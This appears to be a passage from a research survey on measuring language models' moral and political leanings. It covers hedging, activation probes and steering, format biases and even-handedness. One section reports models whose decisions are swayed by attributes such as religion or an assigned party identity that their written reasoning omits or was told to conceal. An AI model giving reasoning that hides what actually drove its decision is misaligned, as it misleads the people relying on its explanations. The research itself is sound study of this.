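A balanced answer might also be an accurate report. People can fail to choose because they have strong reasons on both sides, or because they have hardly any reason on either. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models this difference mathematically. The model describes people who are asked how an automated system should decide, for example, which of two groups a runaway trolley should spare. Each person has several priorities, such as saving the most lives and protecting family, and these need not combine into one preference.

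Applied to a yes-or-no question, each priority j has a weight ωⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The number δⱼ, between −1 and 1, says how strongly the priority favours yes over no. In the simplest version of the model, support for each side is

s⁺ = Σⱼ ωⱼ [δⱼ]₊ and s⁻ = Σⱼ ωⱼ [−δⱼ]₊

where [a]₊ equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Take the doctor again, and suppose that preventing harm and keeping confidences each have a weight of 0.5. If preventing harm favours disclosure by 0.9 and confidentiality opposes it by 0.7, support is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 against.

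Flanigan and Si then calculate the total r = s⁺ + s⁻, which they call valence, and the difference κ = s⁺ − s⁻, which they call decisiveness. If r is below a threshold τᵣ, the person is indifferent. If r is high enough but the size of κ is less than τₖ × r, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person has a clear preference. With thresholds of 0.5 for τᵣ and 0.2 for τₖ, chosen only for illustration, the model gives:

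| Support for | Support against | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.10 | Conflict |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Conflict |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Indifference |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Clear yes |

In the simple formulas, each priority supports only one side and the weights add up to 1, so the total cannot be 1.50. The full model can produce that total because it lets a priority count for both sides when the side it supports depends on what happens in other cases. For instance, someone who wants harm spread fairly across groups could favour either group on the trolley track, depending on which groups the system spares elsewhere.

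A probe with a single no-to-yes scale would at best recover the difference. It would give 0.10 for both a grave dilemma and a question that hardly matters, and a researcher might report the same slight yes for each. In a case of conflict, an answer that sets out two strong arguments and declines to choose would be accurate. In a case of indifference, declining to choose would still be fair, but two forceful arguments would exaggerate the stakes. A balanced answer would hide a verdict only if it came from a model in the last row.

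Forced choices lose the same information. Flanigan and Si warn that people who feel conflicted may answer arbitrarily when forced to pick a side. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Likewise, a model's forced yes may reflect strong reasons on both sides, weak reasons on both sides, or a settled view.

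Whether a language model has anything like separate priorities is an open question. High scores both for and against could simply mean that the model recognises two familiar arguments. The two scores would distinguish conflict from indifference only if they reflect how much each argument influences the model's own choices.

### Where people hesitate and models choose

If hedging reflected conflict, models should hedge where people find a choice hard. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a problem that earlier studies had given to people. Two patients who differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependents need the only available kidney. When forced to choose a patient, people went against the majority in 17 percent of their choices, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent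 for the models. However, the 17 percent figure reflects disagreement between people and is weak evidence of whether any one of them hesitated.

A second version added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in nearly all of the 14 scenarios, while the models seldom did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin with other ways of not choosing, such as saying that both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. The models still nearly always picked a patient.

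In Timoneda's audit, by contrast, most assistants declined to take a position on abortion. The two studies used different models and formats, and a prompt that lists the permitted answers may encourage a choice. Still, the difference suggests that hedging depends more on what a model has learned to do with a topic or format than on how hard the moral question is. The models may have no hidden conflict over kidneys and may rank the patients by a simple rule, as some of them seemed to do in another test, where both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

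Training can also produce indecision in the wrong places. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions in which 132 people either chose a patient or flipped a coin. None of the models ever chose the coin before this training, but they often did afterwards. The best model, Qwen3 14B, predicted 66 percent of people's decisions, up from 45 percent. But more than 60 percent of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. Post-training could similarly teach an assistant to hedge about abortion, whatever its activations contain.

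### What a moral probe would have to measure

None of these studies applied a probe to hedged moral answers, and a literature search found no other study that did. The main obstacle is obtaining labels, because a verdict probe must be trained on questions to which the model gives a clear verdict. Those questions must also be balanced, like Shi's scenarios, so that neither the topic nor the moral theory predicts the verdict. Testing the probe on pairs about prudence or manners, like those of Liga and colleagues, would then show whether it detects anything more specific than good and bad.

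The probe would also need separate outputs for support and opposition. A researcher could check these on cases where a model reliably chooses, cases where it says both sides have strong claims, and cases where it says little is at stake. The kidney scenarios could supply some of these cases, since several of the models have published weights and the options can name different reasons for not choosing. The scores should come from just before the reply, when the model has not yet written out either side's arguments.

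A hedged answer could fairly be said to hide a verdict if support for one side far exceeded support for the other while the written answer stayed balanced. The model should also pick that side when later forced to choose, after correcting for any tendency to say yes or pick the first option. If support were high on both sides, the hedge would be accurate, and a forced yes or no would be misleading.

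## Is the recovered leaning stable across wordings and formats?

A model may answer yes to a moral question but no when the wording or the order of the options changes. The activation score for a question can also change with its wording. Some variation is unavoidable, so a reading counts as stable if the differences between issues, or between models, are larger than the differences between wordings of the same question.

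Suppose a researcher scores a model's activations for two issues, each in three wordings, with positive scores on the conservative side:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Immigration | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

The average scores for the two issues differ by 0.05, while the scores for a single issue span 0.40 across wordings. A researcher would report a conservative leaning on both issues using only wording 2, and a liberal leaning on both using only wording 3. The variance between wordings is 0.04, so if the wordings for one issue are unrelated to those for the other, the standard error of the gap between the issues is √(0.04/3 + 0.04/3), or about 0.16. The gap could easily be chance.

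If each column is instead a template that both issues share, such as "What do you think about" or "Give your verdict on", gun control scores 0.05 higher in every column. The issues then keep the same order even though the sign of their scores changes between templates. A researcher can discover this only by putting every issue into every template. Using wording 3 for gun control and wording 2 for immigration would give scores of −0.10 and 0.25, which reverses the order.

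A model that always says "agree" shows no variation, so small variation alone does not establish a stable leaning. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stability score that rises as a model's positions vary less, including across the 20,000 personas it is told to adopt. A model could therefore score higher by ignoring the personas.

Some rewordings change a question's political slant. For example, a question about "undocumented immigrants" sounds more Democratic than the same question about "illegal aliens". A probe that measures the model's own leaning should score both versions the same. Different scores would count against that interpretation and would fit a probe that recognises partisan text. Similar scores would not prove that the probe measures the model's own leaning, because a model's prediction of how most people would answer could be just as stable.

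Nearly all the research on stability concerns the answers that models give, and very little concerns their activation scores.

### When a model may say "it depends"

The options in a question can matter more than its wording. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values from a list of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy. Models had to prefer one value in the forced-choice version, but could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the other. When those options were available, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent across models.

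The models also chose between two actions in each of 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When neutral answers were allowed here too, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly picked an action. Gemma 3 4B called the options equal about 70 percent of the time, and some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma.

Forced choice shows which option a model prefers but not how strongly. Mahajan and colleagues had the models always write their most probable answer, so a model that favours privacy by 51 to 49 percent would give the same answer as one that favours it by 99 to 1. When a model has no preference, an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the options, determines the answer. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced comparisons often impose a preference where the model may not have one.

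Their results also support using forced choice. They ranked the 16 values twice for each model, once from the direct comparisons and once from the dilemmas, and correlated the two rankings. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 with forced choice in both. It rose to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers only in the comparisons, and it rose for other models too. The preferences a model expressed when it could stay neutral therefore helped predict its forced choices, which would not happen if those choices were only noise. When they allowed neutral answers in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few non-neutral choices remained to rank the values.

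Readers should interpret the rise with some care. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90 percent of them leaves only 12 comparisons for ranking the values. Mahajan and colleagues also excluded models that were neutral more than 99 percent of the time.

They interpret neutral answers as signs of weak or uncertain preferences, but post-training could also teach a model to say "Depends" regardless of its preferences. If a model's forced choices on the pairs where it said "Depends" also predicted its choices in the dilemmas, that would suggest its neutral answers were hiding a preference. The published correlations use only the pairs where the model gave a non-neutral answer, so they leave this untested.

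### The word, the position and the verdict

A model may answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" because it endorses the action, because it favors the word "yes", or because the prompt lists "yes" before "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these influences in ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The study used 20 established moral dilemmas, on subjects such as sacrificing one person for others and assisted dying, in which one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps the rule. Varying how much the models reasoned before answering produced 23 configurations, which were tested in about 1.35 million trials. The main analysis covers 18 of the dilemmas, because two about animals triggered refusals from some providers' models.

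Huang asked both whether the model approves of the rule-breaking action and whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when this means saying "yes" (to "approve"), and p₋ the probability that it endorses the action when this means saying "no" (to "oppose"). Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋

where z estimates the model's stance and b the pull of the word "yes". Both run from −1 to 1. For example, a model might say "yes" to "approve" 30 percent of the time and "no" to "oppose" 80 percent of the time. Its stance is 0.10, slightly in favour, and its word pull is −0.50, strongly towards "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model disapproves, and one who asked only the second would conclude that it approves.

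Huang also switched the printed order of "yes" and "no". The average of b over the two orders gives the effect of the word, and half the difference gives the effect of position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b was −0.91 with "yes" printed first. The published components imply that it was −0.49 with "no" first, which makes the word effect −0.70 and the position effect −0.21.

Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to check for a further bias, called verdict attachment in Huang's paper. Even with these labels, a model could prefer to affirm whatever the question proposes, approving when asked about approval and opposing when asked about opposition.

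| Model, without reasoning | b with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

Negative values mean a pull towards "no" or towards the option printed last. The two Claude models had large surface biases and no clear verdict attachment. GPT-5.6-Luna had the strongest verdict attachment, yet it would pass an ordinary test that only flips the question. In a yes/no format, affirming the question always means saying "yes", so a pull away from the word can cancel a pull towards affirming. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar hidden attachment, of 0.26 in one configuration and 0.32 in another.

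Reasoning before the answer reduced some of these biases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's b by 0.70 towards zero. Luna's b hardly changed, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. All 23 configurations had at least one bias whose 95 percent interval excluded zero, though Huang did not adjust the intervals for multiple comparisons.

Despite these biases, the models had a stable stance on each dilemma. Huang had them rate how acceptable each course of action was, in 24 versions that changed the scale, its direction, the wording and the course being rated. The resulting stance varied between versions by 0.10 to 0.21, while stances across the dilemmas covered the whole range from −1 to 1. Differences between dilemmas accounted for 79 to 97 percent of the variance, depending on the configuration. In the example of gun control and immigration, that share would be close to zero.

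The stance also appeared when the models could answer in their own words. Two judge models both found a clear commitment in 97.5 percent of 23,035 such answers, and the resulting stance correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87. These models did not hedge much, presumably because the prompt asked what they would do. The agreement between the written answers and the ratings shows that forced answers about moral dilemmas can reflect a consistent stance once a researcher corrects for their form. Huang kept the text of the dilemmas fixed, however, so the stance might change if the stories were retold. The dilemmas are also well known, so the models may have seen them in training.

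The word effect could distort what activation probes measure. If the training examples are all answers to "Do you approve?", a probe for approval may learn to detect that the model is about to say "yes". Including questions where "no" expresses approval would prevent this.

### Why close questions are the least stable

Biases from wording should matter most when the model has no strong stance. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

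p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

Here θ is the stance from the ratings, m is the push from the format, and s sets how gradually the answer changes from one side to the other. If m = 0.3 and s = 0.3, a model with a neutral stance (θ = 0) endorses the action 73 percent of the time in one format and 27 percent in the other. With a strong stance (θ = 0.9), the figures are 98 and 88 percent. The same push would change the model's usual answer only in the neutral case.

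A model can therefore look stable because the questions were easy for it. Gemini 3 Flash had small average biases, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close for it, and its fitted curves showed large word and position effects in opposite directions. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning also had small biases, but 17 of the dilemmas were close for it, so its stability is more convincing.

Testing whether answers stay stable across formats could help explain why an assistant hedges. If it hedges about euthanasia because it has no clear stance, small changes in format should easily reverse its forced answers. If it has a strong stance but hedges because of its training, its forced answers should mostly stay on one side. Huang's dilemmas could not test this because the models seldom hedged on them.

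### The same proposition in other words and languages

Studies of political answers often use the Political Compass, a questionnaire with 62 propositions. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave it to seven instruct models in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of the instruction. For example, "What is your opinion on the following proposition" became "Give your verdict on the following proposition". The propositions stayed the same within each language, so the paraphrases test sensitivity to the wording of the request, not of the political issue.

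The language of the questions affected every model's results on both the economic and social axes. Cohere's larger Aya Expanse model gave significantly different results for 53 of the 91 language pairs on the social axis and 44 on the economic axis. Paraphrasing the instruction within a language changed its results little, so language mattered more than the wording of the instruction for this model. English answers were among the furthest to the libertarian left, while the smaller Aya model's Turkish answers were on the authoritarian right. The official translations may differ in meaning or tone, so it is hard to say how much of this variation comes from the models.

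The Qwen models almost always answered, but Llama 3.1 8B gave many unusable answers in some languages, most often in Russian. Its position in Russian is therefore based on fewer propositions than its position in English.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* varies more of the format at once. It tests eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 sampled combinations of language, instruction, answer labels, option order and other factors. If C is the model's position on one axis and s is the combination, the variance of C has two parts:

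Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The variation in a model's answers has two parts. The first is its uncertainty when the prompt stays fixed, and the second is how much its average position shifts from one prompt to another. Making the model always give its most probable answer removes the first part but tends to increase the second, because a small change in the prompt can then switch the answer completely. Such a model would look perfectly stable if it were tested only by repeating one prompt.

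Changing the language typically moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. With no assigned role, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis, a distance from zero several times larger than the typical language effect. With assigned roles, it ranged from −7.42 as a Marxist to 6.94 as a supporter of free markets. Because the differences between roles were much larger than those between languages, this shows that the model can follow a political role consistently, which is different from having a leaning of its own.

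Option order alone can make a model appear to hold a political position. With the standard order, a model that always picked the first option would score 4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half. The study averages over four arrangements, made by reversing the options and their labels, so such a model scores zero. A score near zero may therefore come from a moderate model or from one that ignores the propositions.

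To tell these apart, the study checks how often a model's most probable answers point in the libertarian-left direction. Chance would give 50 percent. Gemma 3 1B scored 50 percent on both axes, so its central position indicates no detectable leaning of this kind. Gemma 3 27B scored 71 percent on the economic axis and 70 percent on the social one.

When told to answer as a centrist, Gemma 3 27B used the "strongly" options much less, down from 61 to 21 percent of its economic answers and from 57 to 26 percent of its social ones. The direction of its answers changed little, with 64 percent of the economic answers and 71 percent of the social ones still leaning libertarian-left. This is slight evidence that a neutral tone can coexist with a consistent direction, although these were forced answers and not hedges.

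Letting the models write freely before choosing an option moved them 0.65 points further left on the economic axis and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction on the social axis, but both intervals include zero. With Qwen's reasoning mode, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the formats, so the sizes are uncertain. Tam argues that forced choice may create the left-wing results in earlier studies. If it were the only cause, room to qualify an answer should have moved the models towards the centre, although these models still had to choose an option at the end.

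*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asks models how they would vote on parliamentary motions. Rewording the request sometimes reversed individual votes in smaller models, but the models' overall ideological positions stayed similar. A researcher could therefore be fairly confident of a model's average position and still be wrong about its view of a particular motion.

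*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar consistency on 92 questions from American voter surveys. It compares a model's answers when told to pretend to be a US voter with its answers under five other framings, including a direct question and a request to answer "as an LLM". It counts refusals as changed answers, so a model can't appear stable just because its refusals were discarded. Consistency across the voter framings could still come from the model steadily predicting how American voters would answer, so consistency under the "as an LLM" framing is more relevant to the model's own position.

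Questions in different formats sometimes differ slightly in meaning. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) presents politicians' social media posts and asks the model separately about agreement, support, favourability, compatibility and alignment. It also has the model reply to or comment on the posts. A model could agree with a post about taxes and still not support the politician's proposal, so different answers to these prompts would not always be inconsistent.

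### Does a leaning carry over from one topic to another?

A leaning should also appear on more than one topic. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched four Llama and Qwen models, each with three to eight billion weights, for an internal basis shared across topics. They studied neurons, which are single numbers computed in the part of each layer that processes each token separately.

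They trained a left-wing and a right-wing version of each model on one topic at a time, using six topics: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. For each neuron, they then measured how much its activation differed between the two versions:

S = √( (1/N) Σ (a_right − a_left)² )

The sum runs over N tokens of generated text. For each of the six topics, the researchers selected about the top 5 percent of neurons. They classified neurons selected for all six topics, about 4.35 percent of all neurons, as general political neurons, and the rest of each topic's selection, about 0.65 percent of all neurons, as topic-specific.

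Zhang and colleagues copied the activations of these neurons from a right-wing version of the model into the original while it wrote. Copying the general neurons' activations moved Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the right on all topics, while copying those of one topic's neurons mainly moved answers on that topic. The other three models behaved similarly.

Freezing the general neurons while training a model to be right-wing on one topic reduced the spread to other topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average shift on those topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 (entirely left-wing) to 1 (entirely right-wing). When randomly chosen neurons were frozen instead, the shift was 0.69. The paper gives the reduction as about 20 percent, which matches the absolute drop of 0.21, but that drop is about a third of the original shift.

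These results show that training a model on one political topic can change components it uses for others. They are weaker evidence of the leaning it had before, because Zhang and colleagues found the neurons by comparing two models they had deliberately made partisan. The same neurons made up nearly nine-tenths of those selected for each topic, so some of them may change a lot under any training of this kind. A comparison with models trained on two non-political writing styles would help rule that out.

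The original models' answers were mostly left-wing, but the format gave little room for balanced answers. The prompt asked for a response that reflected a leaning, and the judge model had only two labels, left and right.

### Activation scores under different wordings

Few activation studies varied the wording, and those that did mostly measured something other than the stability of a leaning.

| Study | What varied | What it measured | Result |
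|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Phrases around political statements | Accuracy in classifying the statements | Accuracy depended on the phrase |
| Kim and colleagues | Ten wordings of a request for an essay | Average score of the essays | Averages combine the wordings |
| Shi | Newly written moral questions | Accuracy in telling rule questions from consequence questions | 59%, against 75% for a keyword search |
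| Gurgurov and colleagues | 11 instructions | Answers after steering | Intended shift under all 11 |

Hu and colleagues' result concerns the politics of the statement the model was reading. Shi's test comes closest to showing instability, but its probe identified the type of question rather than the model's answer. Tam's 84 prompts varied the issue, so they can't separate its effect from that of the wording.

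Gurgurov and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head of Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. The best head classified texts with 90 percent accuracy. They then steered 256 heads, a quarter of the total, along the line between the average liberal and the average conservative activation. The model's Political Compass position moved in the intended direction under every English instruction. The effect of steering therefore held across wordings of the request, but steering strong enough to move the answers could also hide smaller differences between the unsteered scores.

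The same English direction moved answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests a partly shared representation of politics across languages. Steering also made some answers unusable. In Turkish, steering in the liberal direction raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8, which would be more than half of the 62 propositions. In Slovenian, it raised the average only from 0 to 1.1, so the evidence from that language is less affected by this problem.

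Stable answers do not guarantee stable activation scores. A middle layer could respond strongly to the phrase "illegal aliens" while later layers still produce the usual answer. Answers could also change while an earlier layer's score stays the same, because a bias towards "no" or the last option might arise only in later layers. Gurgurov and colleagues had probes, 62 propositions and 11 instructions for the same model. Recording the unsteered probe scores for every proposition under every instruction would show whether scores vary more across propositions than across instructions.

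## Does a decoded leaning affect what the model does?

A stable activation score could come from a model that can predict how partisans talk but favours neither side. Similarly, a speechwriter who has worked for both parties can predict what a Democrat or a Republican would say about gun control, however the speechwriter votes. Evidence of a leaning has to come from what the model does, such as which requests it helps with, which statements it calls biased or which candidate it recommends.

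A leaning read from activations should therefore predict or change behaviour that wasn't used to fit the probe. Suppose a probe trained on congressional tweets gives a model a liberal score when it reads a neutral question about gun control. If the score reflects a leaning, the model should also write a better essay for gun control than against it, or find more faults in a conservative's proposal than in a liberal's.

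Neither kind of result would be conclusive alone. A score can predict behaviour because both respond to the same wording in the prompt, and pushing the activation along a direction can add a slant that the model did not have. The best evidence would be a score that predicts the model's ordinary behaviour and a change in that behaviour when a researcher weakens the same part of the activation.

### Steering on tasks the probe never covered

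Kim and colleagues steered models and rated the statements the models wrote. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied their method to classifying political statements, predicting votes and rewriting slanted text. Zhang trained probes on lawmakers' voting scores, then shifted the activations of the most predictive attention heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B along the resulting directions.

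For the first task, GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements as if from 40 members of Congress, on subjects such as abortion, border control and aid to Ukraine. Each model classified the statements as liberal or conservative while Zhang steered it at seven strengths, from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). Llama 2 labeled most of the statements conservative at −30 and the overwhelming majority liberal at 30.

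The table gives the correlation between the push and the average label. A negative value means that a push to the left made the model call more statements conservative. (Zhang's description of the label codes implies the opposite sign, but the results for Llama 2 fit this one.)

| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
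| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Each correlation comes from only seven averages, so values between about −0.75 and 0.75 could easily be chance. A correlation also measures how steadily the labels moved, not how far. Zhang concludes that steering shifted Llama 2's own position, so that statements looked biased towards the opposite side. Llama 3.1 mostly did the reverse, calling more statements liberal when steered left.

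In the voting task, the three models predicted whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, with the question worded 40 ways. All three kept predicting that a liberal would vote for Biden, whichever way Zhang pushed them. For conservative voters, Qwen's predictions hardly changed and Llama 3.1's moved in the direction Zhang pushed, but Llama 2 predicted Biden more often when pushed to the right.

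Zhang suggests that voting may depend on something other than the ideological direction, or that post-training makes models harder to steer on elections. But the prompt states the voter's ideology, so even a model with a strong leaning should answer that a liberal would choose Biden. The task tests a model's knowledge of voters, and the results would be weak evidence of the model's own preference even if steering had changed every answer.

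The two tasks together also cast doubt on the idea that Llama 2 took up a new position. Pushing Llama 2 to the right made the left-wing answer more likely in both tasks ("liberal" and "Biden"). A conservative standpoint would explain why it detected more liberal bias, but not why it predicted that more conservatives would vote for Biden. In Llama 3.1, a push to the left usually made the left-wing answers more likely. The push may simply have changed the probabilities of certain answer words, in a direction that differs between models.

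The rewriting task is harder to explain this way, because it involves whole sentences. Zhang asked Llama 2 to rewrite the 240 statements to be politically neutral, and GPT-5 judged that the rewrites moved left under a push of −30 and right under a push of 30. One statement was a call to respect privacy and support all students in debates about transgender rights. Under the leftward push, its "neutral version" mentioned a struggle for justice in the face of "systemic oppression and discrimination". Under the rightward push, the text became partly incoherent.

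Steering can therefore put a slant into text that the model presents as neutral, and a hidden leaning might affect a hedged answer in a similar way. The experiment does not show that Llama 2's rewrites have such a slant without steering. The steering was also so strong that ±30 often produced incoherent text in the voting task, so Zhang left that setting out of the task.

Weak effects are hard to interpret too, since the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a range of directions, from the plain difference between two averages to a version corrected for how activations vary. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Zhang steered with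 the probes' coefficients. If politics behaves like sentiment, another direction might have changed the votes more, so the small effects are weak evidence that the models do not use their political information there.

### Party signals that predict voters

An internal signal can predict behaviour well and still be unrelated to the model's preferences. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) used internal signals for political parties to estimate how different groups of people vote. It covered seven models with 7 to 14 billion weights and six national elections: the United States and the United Kingdom in 2024, Germany and the Netherlands in 2021, New Zealand in 2020 and Canada in 2019. Combining these with the voter profiles and wordings gave more than 24 million configurations.

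They first trained a probe for each party on its positions, which they took from online questionnaires that help voters choose a party. They then looked for the parts of the model that promote the party's name. In each layer, the part that processes each token separately produces a sum

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

where each v is a fixed list of numbers, the same for every prompt, and each m says how strongly the current prompt activates it. Ball and colleagues selected the lists whose directions matched a party's probe unusually well or were unusually opposed to it. They kept a list only if reversing its contribution made the party's name less likely.

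The next step was to describe a voter, for example by age, education, employment, income and view of immigration. For each party o, the model's activations gave a score

Aₒ = (1/n) Σᵢ mᵢ cos θᵢ

where n is the number of selected lists and θᵢ is the angle between list i and the party's probe. Ball and colleagues averaged these scores over ten wordings and many voter profiles, in the proportions found in election surveys. They compared the resulting estimates for each group with how people in the surveys had voted, and did the same with estimates from the probabilities the model gave to party names as answers.

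The activations were often closer to the surveys, especially for age, education and employment in the United States and the United Kingdom. They did less well for demographic traits in New Zealand and views on immigration in Germany. Some of the reported gains rely on hindsight because they count only the cases where the activations turned out to be better. Ball and colleagues propose using activations when the model's answers are spread over many categories, but the regression behind this rule also focused on cases where the activations had done better.

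These scores predicted the behaviour of voters, not of the model. Descriptions of a young city dweller and a retired farmer can push the same model's scores towards different parties, and each score's accuracy depends on how such people vote. Four of the six elections took place before any of the models came out, so the models' training text could have included the results. Ball and colleagues state that their findings do not imply that language models "hold" preferences or beliefs.

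One of their checks supports the same point. They strengthened the selected lists while the model answered non-political questions, such as which flavour of ice cream a described person would order. This made the party's name more likely, while strengthening random lists of equal size had no significant effect. The selected lists clearly influence the output, but a model can become more likely to say "Democrat" in an answer about ice cream without favouring the Democrats.

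The study also found that, in most countries, activations had a larger advantage over answers in instruct models than in base models. Post-training therefore seems to move answers further from what the model has learned about voters. This weakens a common argument about hedging, because a gap between activations and answers can arise without the model withholding any view of its own.

### Influences missing from the stated reasoning

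A leaning could also show in a model's decisions, even if its written reasoning never mentions politics. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tests for such influences without access to activations. An automated system writes two versions of an application, with and without some attribute, and compares how often the model accepts each. An attribute counts as an unstated influence if it changes acceptance significantly and the model cites it as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flips.

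Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. In one case, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan, although the finances were identical. The model cited the same debt-to-income ratio in both versions, treating it as disqualifying in one and acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the flipped decisions.

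The influences found in these three tasks involved gender, ethnicity, religion and language, not political party. In a separate test, Arcuschin and colleagues had an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judge propositions from the Political Compass. They told it to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, and in one condition also told it to keep this identity out of its reasoning.

| Assigned identity | Change in agreement | Identity cited | Change when told to conceal | Identity cited when told to conceal |
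|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | +6.5 points | 67% | +14.5 points | 0% |
| Republican | +19.4 points | 18% | +23.4 points | 0% |
| Radical Democrat | +11.3 points | 89% | +12.9 points | 0% |
| Radical Republican | +32.3 points | 48% | +38.7 points | 0% |

Political instructions could thus change answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. But the researchers supplied both the identity and the instruction to hide it, so the test does not show that GPT-3.5-turbo already had a leaning.

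Arcuschin and colleagues found larger changes for Republican identities than for Democrat ones. They see this as indirect evidence of a leaning, because they would expect it if the model's usual answers were already close to a Democrat's. That interpretation is doubtful because the measure counts how often the model agrees with any proposition, left-wing or right-wing, and both identities raised that number. The difference between the two identities was also not significant (p = 0.065).

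The main method would suit the political question better. A researcher could give a model two copies of a job application that differ only in whether the candidate volunteered for a Democratic or a Republican campaign. If the model consistently preferred one party's volunteer but cited the candidate's experience as the reason, that would be evidence of an unstated political influence, even if the model declined to discuss politics.

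### Unequal help for the two sides

A model that states no opinion can still help one side more than the other. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.5. When a user asked it to attack Christianity, it listed harms under ten headings. When asked for the same attack on Islam, it declined a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique that separated the religion from extremist movements.

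To measure this more widely, they wrote requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The requests asked for a case that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, in five wordings, which gave 1,000 pairs of requests. GPT-5.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair used similar framing, and separately how helpful each answer was. The table also includes results from two other tests that Phan and colleagues ran on some of the models. Even-handedness, from a test published by Anthropic, is the share of pairs of opposing requests that a model treats comparably, by helping with both or declining both. Policy position is based on a model's choices between pairs of US policy proposals, and is measured on an axis where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4, Joe Biden at −9.4 and Donald Trump at 9.7.

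| Model | Similar framing | Helpfulness | Even-handedness | Policy position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% | −8.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% | 3.0 |
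| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% | −8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B after their training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% | −5.0 |

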